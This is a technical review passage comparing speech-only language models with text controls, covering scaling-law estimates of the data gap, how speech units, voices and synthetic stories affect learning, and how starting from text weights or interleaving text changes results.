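The gap between a speech-only model and its text control can be measured in accuracy or in data. The accuracy gap is the difference in test accuracy after the same number of hours of training speech. The data gap is how many times more speech the speech-only model needs to reach the same accuracy. Because accuracy rises slowly with more speech, an accuracy gap of a few points can correspond to a very large data gap.

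After 60,000 hours of audiobooks, GSLM2 scored 79.3% on sWUGGY. Its text control had reached 79.5% with transcripts of only 6,000 hours, so the data gap at that score is about ten. The same calculation for the other tests gives very different answers:

| Test | GSLM2, 60,000 hours | Nearest text control scores | Data gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sBLIMP | 71.8% | 71.5% at 60,000 hours | none |
| sWUGGY | 79.3% | 79.5% at 6,000 hours | about 10 |
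| tSC | 84.5% | 84.8% at 6,000 hours | about 10 |
| WordSwap | 79.5% | 80.1% at 6,000 hours | about 10 |
| AgreementSwap | 69.9% | 62.2% at 600 hours, 79.1% at 6,000 | about 35 |
| InflectionSwap | 78.5% | 80.6% at 600 hours | over 100 |

The AgreementSwap figure comes from drawing a straight line between the two text scores, with hours on a logarithmic scale. The last three rows are rough because LongTail-Swap has different items at each training size. Still, any single figure for the data gap averages over abilities that differ a great deal.

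The gap also grew between the two larger training sizes, 6,000 and 60,000 hours. By the same straight-line method, GSLM2's sWUGGY score after 6,000 hours matched that of a text control trained on about 1,800 hours, and its tSC score matched that of one trained on about 1,400. GSLM2 therefore used roughly three times as much data as the text control to reach the same sWUGGY score and four times as much for tSC, compared with about ten times as much after 60,000 hours.

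### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of models of several sizes and then use to predict the results of larger ones. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) lists three ways to fit one, drawn from earlier work on text. Researchers can vary the data for a model of fixed size, vary the model size for a fixed amount of computation, or fit one formula to all their training runs.

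The formula is usually a power law, in which ten times as much data always removes the same fraction of the errors. If the exponent is 0.1, for example, ten times the data leaves $10^{-0.1}$, or 79%, of the errors. A model that gets 30% of the items wrong would get 24% wrong with ten times the data and 19% wrong with a hundred times. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and a larger exponent makes the line steeper.

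Two models with the same exponent have parallel lines, so the data gap between them is constant. If the text model has the larger exponent, the gap grows with scale. Whether speech-only models can catch up therefore depends more on the exponents than on the scores at any one size.

### The estimate that made speech look hopeless

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, made the first estimate of this kind for the language abilities of speech-only models. They trained more than 50 models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on HuBERT units from up to 160,000 hours of English speech, and compared them with Pythia, a family of already trained text models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

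They first modelled the training loss:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $E$ is the loss of an ideal model. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. For speech, they found $\beta = 0.24$, while the law for text they quote has $\beta = 0.35$. Training on ten times as many tokens therefore shrinks the third term by 42% for speech and 55% for text.

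In these models, loss was closely related to accuracy on sBLIMP and both story tests until accuracy neared its limit, though a lower loss doesn't always mean better grammar. Cuervo and Marxer could therefore describe accuracy $Q$ as a power law in computation $C$, with $Q \propto C^{\gamma}$. On grammar, $\gamma$ was 0.066 for text models and 0.021 for speech models, a ratio of 3.14.

That ratio is an exponent, and it is easy to misread as "three times as much". Suppose the text model's computation grows by a factor $c$, which multiplies its accuracy by $c^{0.066}$. To get the same proportional improvement, the speech model's computation has to grow by a factor $c'$ such that

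$$(c')^{0.021} = c^{0.066}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c' = c^{0.066/0.021} = c^{3.14}.$$

The cost of keeping pace depends on the size of the step:

| Growth in the text model's computation | Growth needed for speech: sBLIMP | tSC | sSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 9 times | 3 times | 6.5 times |
| 10 times | 1,400 times | 36 times | 500 times |
| 100 times | 1.9 million times | 1,300 times | 250,000 times |

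The paper states that speech models need $10^{3.14}$ times the increase in computation that a text model needs for the same gain, but this is true only when the text model's computation grows tenfold. The paper's headline claim that speech models improve "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly" describes the worst of its three results.

The ratio compares how fast the two curves rise, not how far apart they are. The paper's other results allow a rough estimate of that distance. The best speech model scored 61.3% on sBLIMP, and the largest Pythia scored 80.0% on the written version. At an exponent of 0.021, the speech model would need about 320,000 times more computation to reach 80.0%. By the usual approximation that training takes $6ND$ operations, that is about 10,000 times what the largest Pythia used. Cuervo and Marxer say that any extrapolation from their curves is optimistic, because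 accuracy improves more slowly as it approaches its limit.

The paper gives a tSC score of 78.0% for its best model, but Higuchi and colleagues list 75.4% for the same model. The difference is unexplained but too small to change the argument.

### Why the estimate is probably too pessimistic

Ramapuram and colleagues criticise the fixed training settings, which included the maximum learning rate and the weight decay, which keeps weights small. The best settings usually change as a model grows, so the larger speech models may have performed below their potential, which would make the speech curve too flat.

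A second problem is the choice of text models. Pythia trained on written text from many sources, while the speech models trained mostly on audiobooks, parliamentary recordings and synthesised children's stories, so the two curves differ in subject matter as well as medium. Every Pythia model, whatever its size, trained on about 300 billion tokens. Cuervo and Marxer recognise that these models are probably overtrained, and say that better-trained ones would widen the gap. They are probably right about the distance between the curves, but better-trained models may bring the slopes closer together.

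Under the scaling law for text that the paper quotes, the loss of the smallest Pythia model is about 1.8 above the ideal. A better split between parameters and tokens would have reduced this excess to about 1.0 for the same computation. The largest Pythia model had a nearly perfect split, so its excess is 0.33 either way. The small models therefore look worse than they would have with a better split, while the large ones look about right, which makes the text curve too steep. If so, the true ratio of exponents is smaller than 3.14.

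The estimated rate of improvement also depends on how accuracy is measured. Guessing scores 50% on these tests, but a power law in accuracy measures progress from 0%. If a text model improves from 65% to 80% and a speech model from 52% to 64%, both scores grow by a factor of 1.23, which is equal progress under the power law. Measured from 50%, the text model's lead over guessing doubles and the speech model's grows sevenfold. It isn't clear which comparison is fairer, and an exponent that depends on this choice is an unreliable basis for predictions over many powers of ten.

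The most serious limitation is that a scaling law describes only one design. GSLM2 scored 67.2% on sBLIMP after training on 6,000 hours of speech, using about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The best model in the 2024 study used about $4 \times 10^{20}$, and its scaling curve implies that it would need nearly 80 times more to reach the same score. GSLM2's design therefore reached this score with a few hundred times less computation than the older design would need, although the two counts of operations aren't exactly comparable.

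### Scaling a model that works on continuous sound

Ramapuram and colleagues chose training settings more carefully in their study of speech diffusion models, which turn noise into speech. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay on a model with 36 million parameters and adjusted them for other sizes using established rules. They trained models with about 600,000 to 11.5 billion parameters at ten levels of computation, from $10^{18}$ to $10^{21}$ operations, trying several splits between model size and data at each level.

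These models can't easily give the probability of a recording, which rules out tests like sBLIMP. Their comparison of phoneme runs in generated and real speech instead uses a measure they call the phoneme Jensen–Shannon divergence (pJSD). For runs of length $n$, it is

$$\mathrm{pJSD}_n = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g p_G(g)\log\frac{p_G(g)}{m(g)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_g p_R(g)\log\frac{p_R(g)}{m(g)}$$

where $g$ is a run of phonemes, $p_G(g)$ and $p_R(g)$ are its shares in generated and real speech, and $m(g)$ is the average of the two shares. If the shares are identical, the result is 0. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 if the two kinds of speech have no runs in common. As an invented example, suppose a language has only two phonemes, which are equally common in real speech but make up 75% and 25% of the generated speech. The divergence is then about 0.05.

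The divergence fell predictably with more computation, so the models learned more of the sound structure of English as they grew, much as models built on units do. The fitted law had an average error of about 1% for sequences of five phonemes and 4.5% for single phonemes.

At high levels of computation, many different splits between model size and data gave a loss within 0.001 of the best. A team with too few recordings might therefore be able to compensate by training a larger model on what it has, though a difference of 0.001 is large here. The best run's loss was 0.0061 and the lowest possible loss under the fitted law was 0.0055, which leaves room for only 0.0006 of further improvement.

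The largest model had 16 billion parameters and trained on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It generated one minute of speech from up to five minutes of context, while the earlier runs generated half a minute from ten seconds. Its loss was 0.0047, below the supposed minimum. At one generation setting, its pJSD was 0.181, compared with 0.225 for the best earlier run.

It is hard to tell what produced the improvement because the new model was larger, had more context, trained on unfiltered recordings in several languages, and received features from Whisper. Losses for such different tasks also aren't strictly comparable.

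The evidence for the model's weak long-range coherence seems informal. Ramapuram and colleagues compare the model with earlier runs using loss, phoneme statistics and automatic ratings of the audio, none of which directly measures coherence over a minute. Their conclusion probably rests on listening to the output, which is reasonable evidence of a serious weakness but doesn't show how fast the weakness is shrinking.

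### Six million hours of conversation

Higuchi and colleagues trained GSLM2 on a comparable amount of speech and measured its progress on paired tests. They combined a public collection of conversational speech with recordings licensed from two companies. They trained on subsets of 600, 6,000, 60,000 and 600,000 hours, and used the full 6 million hours for the largest models. They increased model size with the data, from 90 million to 6.5 billion parameters. At each size, they also trained a text model on machine transcripts as a control.

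The largest GSLM2 scored 80.7% on sWUGGY, 72.9% on sBLIMP, 90.5% on tSC and 63.2% on sSC. The sSC score is the best evidence so far that a speech-only model can learn some inference. Guessing is very unlikely to produce a score that high on 1,871 stories, but a model would score about the same if it solved 26% of them and guessed on the rest.

The gains on words and grammar were much smaller. This model had a hundred times as much training speech and five times as many parameters as the GSLM2 trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, yet it scored only 1.4 points higher on sWUGGY and 1.1 higher on sBLIMP. The recordings may partly explain the small gains, because conversation is messier than audiobooks and one part of sWUGGY uses words from audiobooks.

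To estimate the trend, Higuchi and colleagues fitted a power law to the errors of each kind of model, averaged over sWUGGY, sBLIMP and tSC. Using errors avoids one fault of the 2024 study, in which progress could appear to stall merely because accuracy was close to 100%. The last two columns below are calculated from the exponents.

| Model | Exponent | Errors removed by 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the errors |
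|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 0.073 | 15% | 13,000 times |
| GSLM2 | 0.060 | 13% | 100,000 times |
| SpidR 2.0, one stream | 0.055 | 12% | 300,000 times |
| SpidR | 0.040 | 9% | 34 million times |

Even the text control improves slowly on this measure, so halving its errors through scale alone would also take an enormous amount of data. GSLM2 improves much faster on tSC (exponent 0.116) than on sWUGGY (0.044). Ten times as much speech removes about 23% of its errors on tSC and 10% on sWUGGY.

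The exponents imply that the gap between GSLM2 and text grows slowly with scale. Each time the text control gets ten times as much data, GSLM2 needs about $10^{0.073/0.060}$, or 16 to 17 times as much, to match the improvement. The older SpidR model needs 67 times as much. Each exponent comes from only five models, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so the gap between GSLM2 and text could be constant, though it looks unlikely to shrink.

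The paper's main claim, that the data gap falls from about four powers of ten to two, compares two speech models at the same size. At 6 million hours, SpidR would need roughly 10,000 times more speech to match the text control, and GSLM2 roughly 100 times more. The gap fell because the researchers changed the design, and their curves don't show it falling as the data grows.

Higuchi and colleagues found that about three quarters of the rise in the exponent came from replacing SpidR's units with those of a better encoder, SpidR 2.0. Modelling six streams mostly gave a constant reduction in errors at every size. The encoder's training data stayed fixed at 960 hours of speech, so only the language model grew along these curves. Growing both might give a steeper curve.

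The number of passes over the training data also differed between sizes, which could affect the curves. If conversation produces tokens and units at about the same rate as audiobooks, the text control went through its 6 million hours of transcripts about four times and GSLM2 went through the recordings less than twice, both far fewer passes than at 60,000 hours. Longer training might have raised the scores at the largest size, but it is unclear which model would have gained more.

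### Whether the two studies contradict each other

On scale alone, the GSLM2 results support Ramapuram and colleagues. GSLM2 averaged 81.4% over the three tests, and a hundredfold data gap implies about 86% for the text control. Closing that gap of about five points with more recordings would take a hundred times 6 million hours, which is 600 million hours, or about 68,000 years of continuous speech. Even a collection of tens of millions of hours is at least several times too small.

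The studies disagree more about how much improved designs can help. GSLM2's design shrank the gap by a factor of about 100. One or two more improvements of that size would reduce the speech required to an amount that existing collections could supply. Such improvements are not guaranteed, and the recordings would also have to be of good enough quality.

Whether more data and computation would fix long-form coherence is still an open question, because the two groups tested different things. For GSLM2, Higuchi and colleagues report continuations of up to ten seconds, from models trained on at most 60,000 hours of audio. The diffusion model failed over much longer stretches. A model can choose the right ending 90% of the time on tSC and still become incoherent when it generates a story itself, since each mistake becomes part of the context for the next sentence.

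### What children show about the amount of speech needed

Children seem to be a counterexample to all these curves. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 17,500 hours by the age of four. The child has heard much less speech than that, since babies sleep more than 12 hours a day and nobody talks all day. If, for illustration, people talk within earshot for three hours a day, the child has heard about 4,400 hours of speech. The largest GSLM2 trained on more than a thousand times as much.

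The GSLM2 trained on 6,000 hours of speech is therefore the fairest one to compare with a four-year-old. On sSC, neither this model nor its text control did clearly better than guessing, so sound input can't be the whole reason the models failed.

The models also had advantages that children lack. By the same rough calculation as before, this GSLM2 went through its recordings about 41 times, or nearly 250,000 hours of listening. The recordings were also clear readings of books. When Higuchi and colleagues used 6,000 hours of European Parliament speech instead, the score fell from 76.3% to 65.6% on sWUGGY and from 67.2% to 57.2% on sBLIMP. Speech in a home with a television on and several people talking is probably no easier to learn from than parliamentary speech.

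Children also see, act and learn from other people's responses, as Dupoux, LeCun and Malik stress. If this explains most of the difference, a network that only listens may need far more speech than a child does. If people instead learn more from each sentence because of how the brain works, better learning methods might let a listening network do much the same. The scaling curves can't show which explanation is right, because every model on them learns only by prediction from recordings or transcripts.

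The claim that speech-only models have reached the level of a three- or four-year-old doesn't help much either. Neither Ramapuram and colleagues nor Cuervo and Marxer, whom they cite, report children's scores on the tests used to support it. The human scores in that literature come from the people who rated the story tests.

Many test items would also be unsuitable for small children. A four-year-old may reject "dogs eats meat" but have no opinion about a sentence on what most governments appreciate, and may not know that an uncommon word from a nineteenth-century novel is real. A low score could reflect the child's vocabulary or attention span. The largest GSLM2 matched the human raters on tSC but scored nearly 17 points below them on sSC, so its performance would be classed as adult or much younger depending on the test.

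## Why speech is harder to learn from, and what adding text changes

The scaling curves show how much more data speech-only models need, but not why. Researchers suspect several causes. Speech units don't line up with words, and they make very long sequences. The same word is turned into different units depending on the speaker's voice and the room. The recordings may also contain less worth learning than written text does.

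To tell these causes apart, researchers can turn text into speech one change at a time and measure how far the scores fall, or they can add text to a speech model and see what improves.

### Turning text into speech in steps

In *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) encoded the same roughly 50,000 hours of audiobooks in six ways. They trained a separate language model with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on each version until it stopped improving. Three of the versions use phones, the individual sounds of speech, which an automatic tool matched to the recordings.

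| What the model reads | Symbols per second | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | tSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in 2,048 common pieces | 4.5 | 85.1 | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| Text, letter by letter | 14.5 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| Phones merged into 2,048 common pieces | 4.0 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 70.9 |
| Phones, one by one | 10.0 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 66.6 |
| Phones, repeated for as long as each lasts | 50 | 85.5 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
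| HuBERT units, repeats kept | 50 | 50.8 | 57.3 | 52.9 |

Replacing spelling with sound lowers scores very little. The largest drop is 2.7 points on tSC, between text pieces and phone pieces. So the fact that speech units record sound and not meaning can't be a serious obstacle, contrary to what Choi and colleagues feared. Letters don't record meaning either, and a model can learn it from context in both cases.

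Repeating each phone for as long as the speaker holds it lowers scores by 8.3 points on both sBLIMP and tSC but does not lower them on sWUGGY. Wang and colleagues conclude that long sequences with uncertain durations make grammar and story content harder to learn. Some of the loss may come from scoring, though, because a sentence's probability then depends partly on how long the synthesiser held each sound, which has little to do with grammar. GSLM2's sBLIMP score fell by 11 points when Higuchi and colleagues counted repeated positions.

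The last step, from repeated phones to HuBERT units, lowers sWUGGY accuracy to chance. Wang and colleagues attribute this to variation in voice and intonation, which they call the most damaging of their three factors. They argue that the model can't memorise a word because the word has one spelling but a huge number of possible unit sequences.

That explanation is plausible, but this step changes more than voice and intonation. The phones came from transcripts, so the aligner already had the correct words. HuBERT units contain clustering errors and vary with the neighbouring sounds. The result is also surprisingly low, since Poli and colleagues' HuBERT-unit model scored 65.5% on sWUGGY with about a ninth of the parameters and an eighth of the speech. Wang and colleagues used 2,048 clusters, compared with Poli and colleagues' 256, and kept the repeated units that most speech-only models leave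 out. A version without repeats would show how much variation alone lowers the score. The 35-point drop probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary speech-only models.

The story results also need some caution. Wang's text model got 73.6% on tSC, while the text control that Higuchi and colleagues trained on a similar amount of audiobook transcripts got 89.2%. Wang's models may have trained on passages too short to teach them what makes a story coherent, so there would be less of that ability to lose in going from text to speech.

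Wang and colleagues also applied each model's final output step to its inner layers, to see how early the model could tell real words from invented ones. The models that read word pieces could do so in the first few layers. Those that read single letters or phones needed more layers, and the one that read repeated phones needed even more, although its final score was the same. A model that needs many layers to put words together has fewer left for grammar and meaning.

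### Phonemes without spaces or punctuation

The phone models show that a language model can learn from sounds alone if the sounds are clean. Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *From Babble to Words*, examined what is lost when written text becomes a stream of sounds. They took a text of 100 million words, more than half of it transcribed or scripted speech, and split it into single characters, removed the gaps between words, and replaced spelling with phonemes. They trained the text model GPT-2 on all eight combinations of these three changes.

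The table shows the average effect of each change, in points, across the four pairs of models that differ only in that change. The supplement is five more tests in the style of BLiMP. BabySLM uses short, simple sentences suited to what children hear. GLUE measures language understanding after extra training.

| Change | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | BabySLM grammar | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters in place of pieces | +0.4 | −1.4 | +7.6 | −3.5 |
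| No gaps between words | −2.9 | −1.9 | −10.8 | −1.5 |
| Phonemes in place of spelling | −2.7 | −7.4 | −3.8 | −1.1 |

With all three changes, the model scored 72.5% on BLiMP, compared with 77.8% for ordinary text. Goriely and colleagues found that many of the items that became harder depend on information that exists only in writing, such as punctuation. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

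This is close to the text control on phonetic spelling that would show how much spelling and spaces help a text model. For grammar, they help by about five points. That is smaller than most of the grammar gaps between speech-only models and their text controls, so the rest of those gaps must come from the sound itself or from the units. But the phoneme stream is idealised. The conversion tool gives words a standard dictionary pronunciation, and it doesn't even weaken the vowel in "a", as English speakers usually do.

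### Units closer to the size of words

An obvious remedy for long sequences is to use longer units. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, asked whether this should help even in principle. He measured how many bits per second a language model needs to encode the content of speech:

$$\text{bitrate} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

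Here $D$ is the length of the recording in seconds, $w_t$ is the unit at position $t$, and $P_\theta$ is the model's probability for it. A lower bitrate means the model predicts the speech better.

The choice of unit makes no difference to a perfect model's bitrate. If "New" were always followed by "York", a perfect model would give "York" a probability of 1 after "New", so "York" would add $-\log_2 1 = 0$ bits and merging the two words into one unit would save nothing. The choice does matter for real models because they are limited, but it made only a modest difference in Kamper's experiment. A transformer with about 20 million parameters needed 29.56 bits per second with phones and 28.07 with whole words, which is 5% less. Adding 5,000 common multi-word units raised the bitrate to 29.27.

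Kamper worked with phones from transcripts, and his units can all be turned back into those phones without loss. Units found in real recordings lose information. When an algorithm sorts stretches of sound into clusters, it discards whatever distinguishes two sounds in the same cluster, and no language model can recover it.

Visser and colleagues trained the same language model on 6,000 hours of speech with ZeroSyl's syllable-like units and with two earlier kinds of unit. The model scored 60.5% on sBLIMP with ZeroSyl units, 59.1% with Sylber units and 56.4% with SyllableLM units. Its grammar score with ZeroSyl units also kept rising as the training data grew to 60,000 hours, while the score with SpidR's much shorter units levelled off.

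ZeroSyl may trail SpidR on sWUGGY because its clustering groups similar syllables together. ZeroSyl has 9,116 units, but Kamper counted 13,656 different syllables in the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, so some syllables have to share a unit. If "brick" and "blick" fell into the same cluster, the model would give them the same score. In addition, only about half of ZeroSyl's segments match a true syllable's start and end to within 50 milliseconds.

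Shorter sequences therefore don't guarantee good results. ZeroSyl's units come at almost the same rate as the phone pieces in the Wang experiment, which reached 75.0% on sBLIMP, although its model was larger and had more data. A word nearly always produces the same phone pieces, which is a great advantage.

Cuervo and Marxer tried to shorten sequences in another way, by merging frequent runs of HuBERT units into a vocabulary of 5,000 longer pieces, as text tokenisers do with letters. This reduced their training data from 10.9 billion units to 6.3 billion. Training loss improved with scale at least as well as before, but accuracy on grammar and stories improved more slowly, and accuracy on sSC didn't seem to improve. They had expected the opposite and don't explain the result.

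The phoneme experiment suggests that merging units can hurt a model when word boundaries aren't marked. Goriely and colleagues merged phonemes into pieces without marking the gaps between words, so pieces could run across word boundaries. On BabySLM, that model scored 74.7% on grammar and 71.2% at telling real words from invented ones, while the model that read single phonemes scored 83.9% and 87.8%. Speech units have no marked word boundaries either, and they can vary between speakers. If two speakers produce slightly different units for "cat", merging can turn one word into several unrelated pieces. The phone pieces in the Wang experiment avoided this variation because their input was consistent.

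The quality of the units seems to matter more than their length alone. In the TWIST paper, Hassid and colleagues compared two HuBERT encoders with 500 clusters each. A model trained from random weights scored 66.7% on sWUGGY with the usual encoder, which produces 50 vectors per second, and 79.4% with a new one that produces 25. On sBLIMP the score rose from 50.8% to 54.8%. The new encoder had also trained on much more varied recordings, so the lower rate may not explain the whole gain. GSLM2 avoids choosing a single level of detail by using units from six layers.

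### Voices, rooms and kinds of silence

ZeroSyl also provides a clear example of harmful variation. When Visser and colleagues first sorted WavLM's vectors into 10,000 clusters, nearly 900 of them represented silence. Pauses sound different depending on the room and microphone, but those differences carry no linguistic information. Replacing the silence clusters with a single unit raised sBLIMP from 58.6% to 60.5% and sWUGGY from 67.0% to 68.0%.

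Voices are harder to deal with. In *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization*, Komatsu, Kawakita and colleagues (2026) examined SD-HuBERT, an encoder that earlier researchers had trained further to find syllables. Its training sorted whole recordings into categories. They found that knowing a recording's category removed 61% of the uncertainty about who was speaking, so the encoder had learned a good deal about voices when it should have learned about language.

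One method changes the training so that recognising the voice doesn't help. One copy of the encoder processes the original recording, and another processes a version with altered pitch and resonance, so that a woman's voice sounds like a man's or the reverse. The second copy is trained to reproduce the first copy's vectors, averaged over stretches of two seconds, and can do this only by relying on what the two versions share. The resulting encoder found syllables better than earlier methods did.

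Komatsu and colleagues then trained a speech-text model on the new units. On tests of grammar and meaning, it scored 7% higher on average, in relative terms, than SpiRit-LM, another speech-text model. The units alone can't explain that gain, because the training material included synthetic readings of simple children's stories, which improve story scores by themselves.

### Spoken stories made for learning

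Cuervo and Marxer suspected that ordinary recordings are poor material for learning how events connect. An audiobook's plot develops over many pages, but their models could process only about a dozen sentences at once. Collections made for speech recognition often consist of fragments with no story. So Cuervo and Marxer had a synthesiser read aloud Tiny Stories, a collection of short, simple children's stories written by a language model. This produced 72,000 hours of speech, in which each story fits into the model's context.

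At every model size, models trained on the synthetic stories did better on both tSC and sSC than models trained on the same number of units from audiobooks.

The same synthesiser voice had read both the training and test stories, so the models might have done better only because the voice was familiar. To check this, Cuervo and Marxer made a new version of the test with several voices from a different synthesiser, and the advantage remained.

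That rules out a familiar voice, but the models trained on stories may still have learned more because their input was easier to decode, not because its content was better. Speech from one synthetic voice is far more uniform than recordings of thousands of volunteers reading books at home. Having the synthesiser read the audiobooks as well would separate these explanations. The stories also resemble the test, which consists of five-sentence stories about everyday events, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of understanding.

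### Starting from a text model's weights

Adding text can also test what speech models lack. If they lack knowledge of language, a speech model that starts from a text model's weights should do much better than one that starts from random weights.

Hassid and colleagues found that TWIST, which starts from a text model, gave a small but consistent advantage. With 350 million parameters and the better encoder, it raised sWUGGY scores from 79.4% to 81.4% and sBLIMP scores from 54.8% to 56.2%. With 1.3 billion parameters, the gains were 0.6 and 0.5 points. Changing the encoder had helped several times as much.

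Starting from a text model's weights did save a lot of training. With a tenth of the speech, TWIST models did about as well as models that started from random weights and trained on all of it, and they reached the same perplexity in about a quarter of the training steps. Not every trained network gave this advantage, since a model that started from the weights of an image generator did substantially worse than one that started from random weights.

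A text model with 1.3 billion parameters has already learned most of the grammar tested by sBLIMP, yet TWIST, which starts from the weights of a text model, scored 57.0% at that size. The grammatical knowledge in those weights hardly affects the probabilities TWIST assigns to speech units. Hassid and colleagues reported no major transfer of semantic knowledge.

*Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that train on speech and text together. Models that started from text weights and models that started from random weights improved similarly on sWUGGY, and both reached about 60%. Starting from text weights made training less stable but gave an early advantage on written tests of knowledge, such as 40.5% against 29.9% on choosing sensible endings for written passages.

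### Mixing speech and text during training

Text has a larger effect when it stays in the training data. SpiRit-LM started from a text model and was then trained on sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence. These sequences come from transcripts aligned with recordings, with some words given as text and others as speech units. For example, after the written words "the monkey climbed the", the model may have to predict the speech units for "tree". This pushes it to represent the written and spoken forms of a word in related ways.

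The best comparison comes from three versions of Moshi, which all have 7 billion parameters and trained on 7 million hours of speech. Higuchi and colleagues list their scores alongside other systems:

| Model | sWUGGY | sBLIMP | tSC | sSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, speech only | 74.8 | 59.9 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| Moshi, text weights, then speech only | 74.3 | 58.9 | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| Moshi, text weights, then speech and text | 72.6 | 58.8 | 83.0 | 60.8 |
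| SpiRit-LM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 82.9 | 61.0 |
| GSLM2, speech only, 6 million hours | 80.7 | 72.9 | 90.5 | 63.2 |

As Moshi gets more text, its story scores rise and its word and grammar scores fall slightly. The 3.9-point gain on sSC is more than twice the sampling error of the difference, so it is probably real, though each version was trained only once. Cuervo and Marxer's comparison of SpiRit-LM with a speech-only model that has the same number of parameters and training tokens shows a larger effect. The speech-only model scored 58.0% on sBLIMP, 72.9% on tSC and 54.8% on sSC. SpiRit-LM's grammar score was almost the same, but it scored 10 points higher on tSC and 6 points higher on sSC.

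GSLM2's scores show that a model can do at least as well on all four tests without text, given millions of hours of speech and better units. Adding text mostly reduces the amount of speech needed to reach the same result. BSLM, a speech-text model with 4 billion parameters, reached 61.3% on sSC with 220,000 hours of speech. GSLM2 scored 57.6% with 60,000 hours and passed 61.3% only when trained on 6 million. According to *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, the earlier *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* showed that the semantic abilities of models trained on interleaved speech and text grow faster with scale than those of speech-only models.

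### A text-like stage inside the model

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* offers a possible reason why mixing speech and text helps. A language model's last step turns its internal vectors into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied this step to the vectors in earlier layers to see which tokens each layer was closest to predicting. They used 282 short spoken prompts, such as "The capital of France is".

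In a model built on the text model Llama 3.2, the first few layers favoured speech units. From about layer 2 to layer 25, most of the probability was on text tokens, and in the last layers it returned to speech units. For 62% of the spoken words, the correct written word was among the ten most probable tokens in at least one layer while the speaker was saying it. For 42% of the prompts, the written answer also reached the top ten in some layer before the model produced it. Wrong words matched for frequency reached the top ten much less often.

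Although no one had trained it to transcribe speech, the model seems to work out words as it goes. At one point it gave "why" for the beginning of "white", and "king" for the beginning of "kingdom". It sometimes settled on a similar-sounding wrong word, such as "line" for "lime".

The researchers then trained versions of the model with different starting weights and training data:

| Starting weights | Training data | Spoken words recovered as text |
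|---|---|---|
| Text model | Speech, text and one third interleaved | 48.8% |
| Text model | Speech, text and two thirds interleaved | 49.1% |
| Text model | Speech, text and five sixths interleaved | 2.7% |
| Text model | Speech and text, never interleaved | 3.8% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random | Speech and text, never interleaved | 5.8% |
| Random | Speech, text and one third interleaved | 2.2% |

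The text-like stage appears clearly only when a text model trains on a moderate share of interleaved sequences. The row for a text model trained only on speech corresponds to the TWIST recipe, and its 0.2% would help explain why that recipe transfers so little knowledge. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the method can detect only information that lines up with the model's output step, and speech-only training does nothing to keep the model's text outputs in order. More sensitive probes recovered more words, but the researchers didn't run them on all the versions.

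Models that transcribed more words internally also more often preferred a true spoken fact to a false one (a rank correlation of 0.70). The researchers don't claim that one causes the other, and they point out that the models with random weights transcribed some words but did poorly on the facts. Showing that the text-like stage helps the models answer would require suppressing it and checking whether the answers got worse.

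### Natural sounds in weak sentences

*Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* measured what a text stream adds when a model generates speech. The researchers trained some models on speech alone and others on speech together with its transcript. The second kind writes its text slightly ahead of the matching speech, so the text can serve as a plan. Both kinds started from the weights of the same text model, and a separate text model again scored their continuations by perplexity.

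The text stream reduced perplexity by a factor of 2.4 to 5.1, depending on the training data and the prompts. The comparison slightly favours the model with text, because it received a transcript of the opening words, while the speech-only model had to recognise them. But a large gap also appeared when the models had no prompt. Five text models ranked the results almost identically, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the gap.

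The other measure was pJSD, the difference between generated and real speech in how often short runs of phones occur. Here the runs were five phones long, and lower is better. These are the results for models that trained on and continued the same kind of internet speech, including two sizes of Llama-Mimi, which starts from a text model and trains on speech alone:

| Model | Parameters | Hours of speech | Perplexity | pJSD |
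|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 456 million | 10,000 | 182.1 | 0.51 |
| Speech only | 456 million | 45,000 | 149.3 | 0.51 |
| Speech only | 1.16 billion | 10,000 | 170.2 | 0.51 |
| Speech and text | 456 million | 10,000 | 52.7 | 0.51 |
| Llama-Mimi | 973 million | 240,000 | 86.5 | 0.50 |
| Llama-Mimi | 7.54 billion | 240,000 | 52.6 | 0.50 |

Adding text to the small model cut perplexity by more than two thirds. If we ignore the other differences between the designs, this is the same effect as using about 17 times the parameters and 24 times the speech. The phone measure, pJSD, hardly changed.

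This is partly because the runs are so short. Words average about 3.6 phones in the audiobooks Kamper used, so a run of five phones usually covers one word and part of a neighbouring one. A model that chose each word to fit only the word before it could do well on these runs, even if its sentences made no sense as a whole. So a good pJSD score is evidence that a model produces English-sounding words and plausible word pairs, but only weak evidence that its sentences make sense.

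The measure may also have reached its floor. A few thousand short continuations contain only a small sample of the possible runs of five phones, so two samples of real speech of that size would also differ noticeably. If most of the 0.51 comes from this sampling difference, the measure couldn't detect an improvement. Comparing two halves of the real recordings would show how low it can go.

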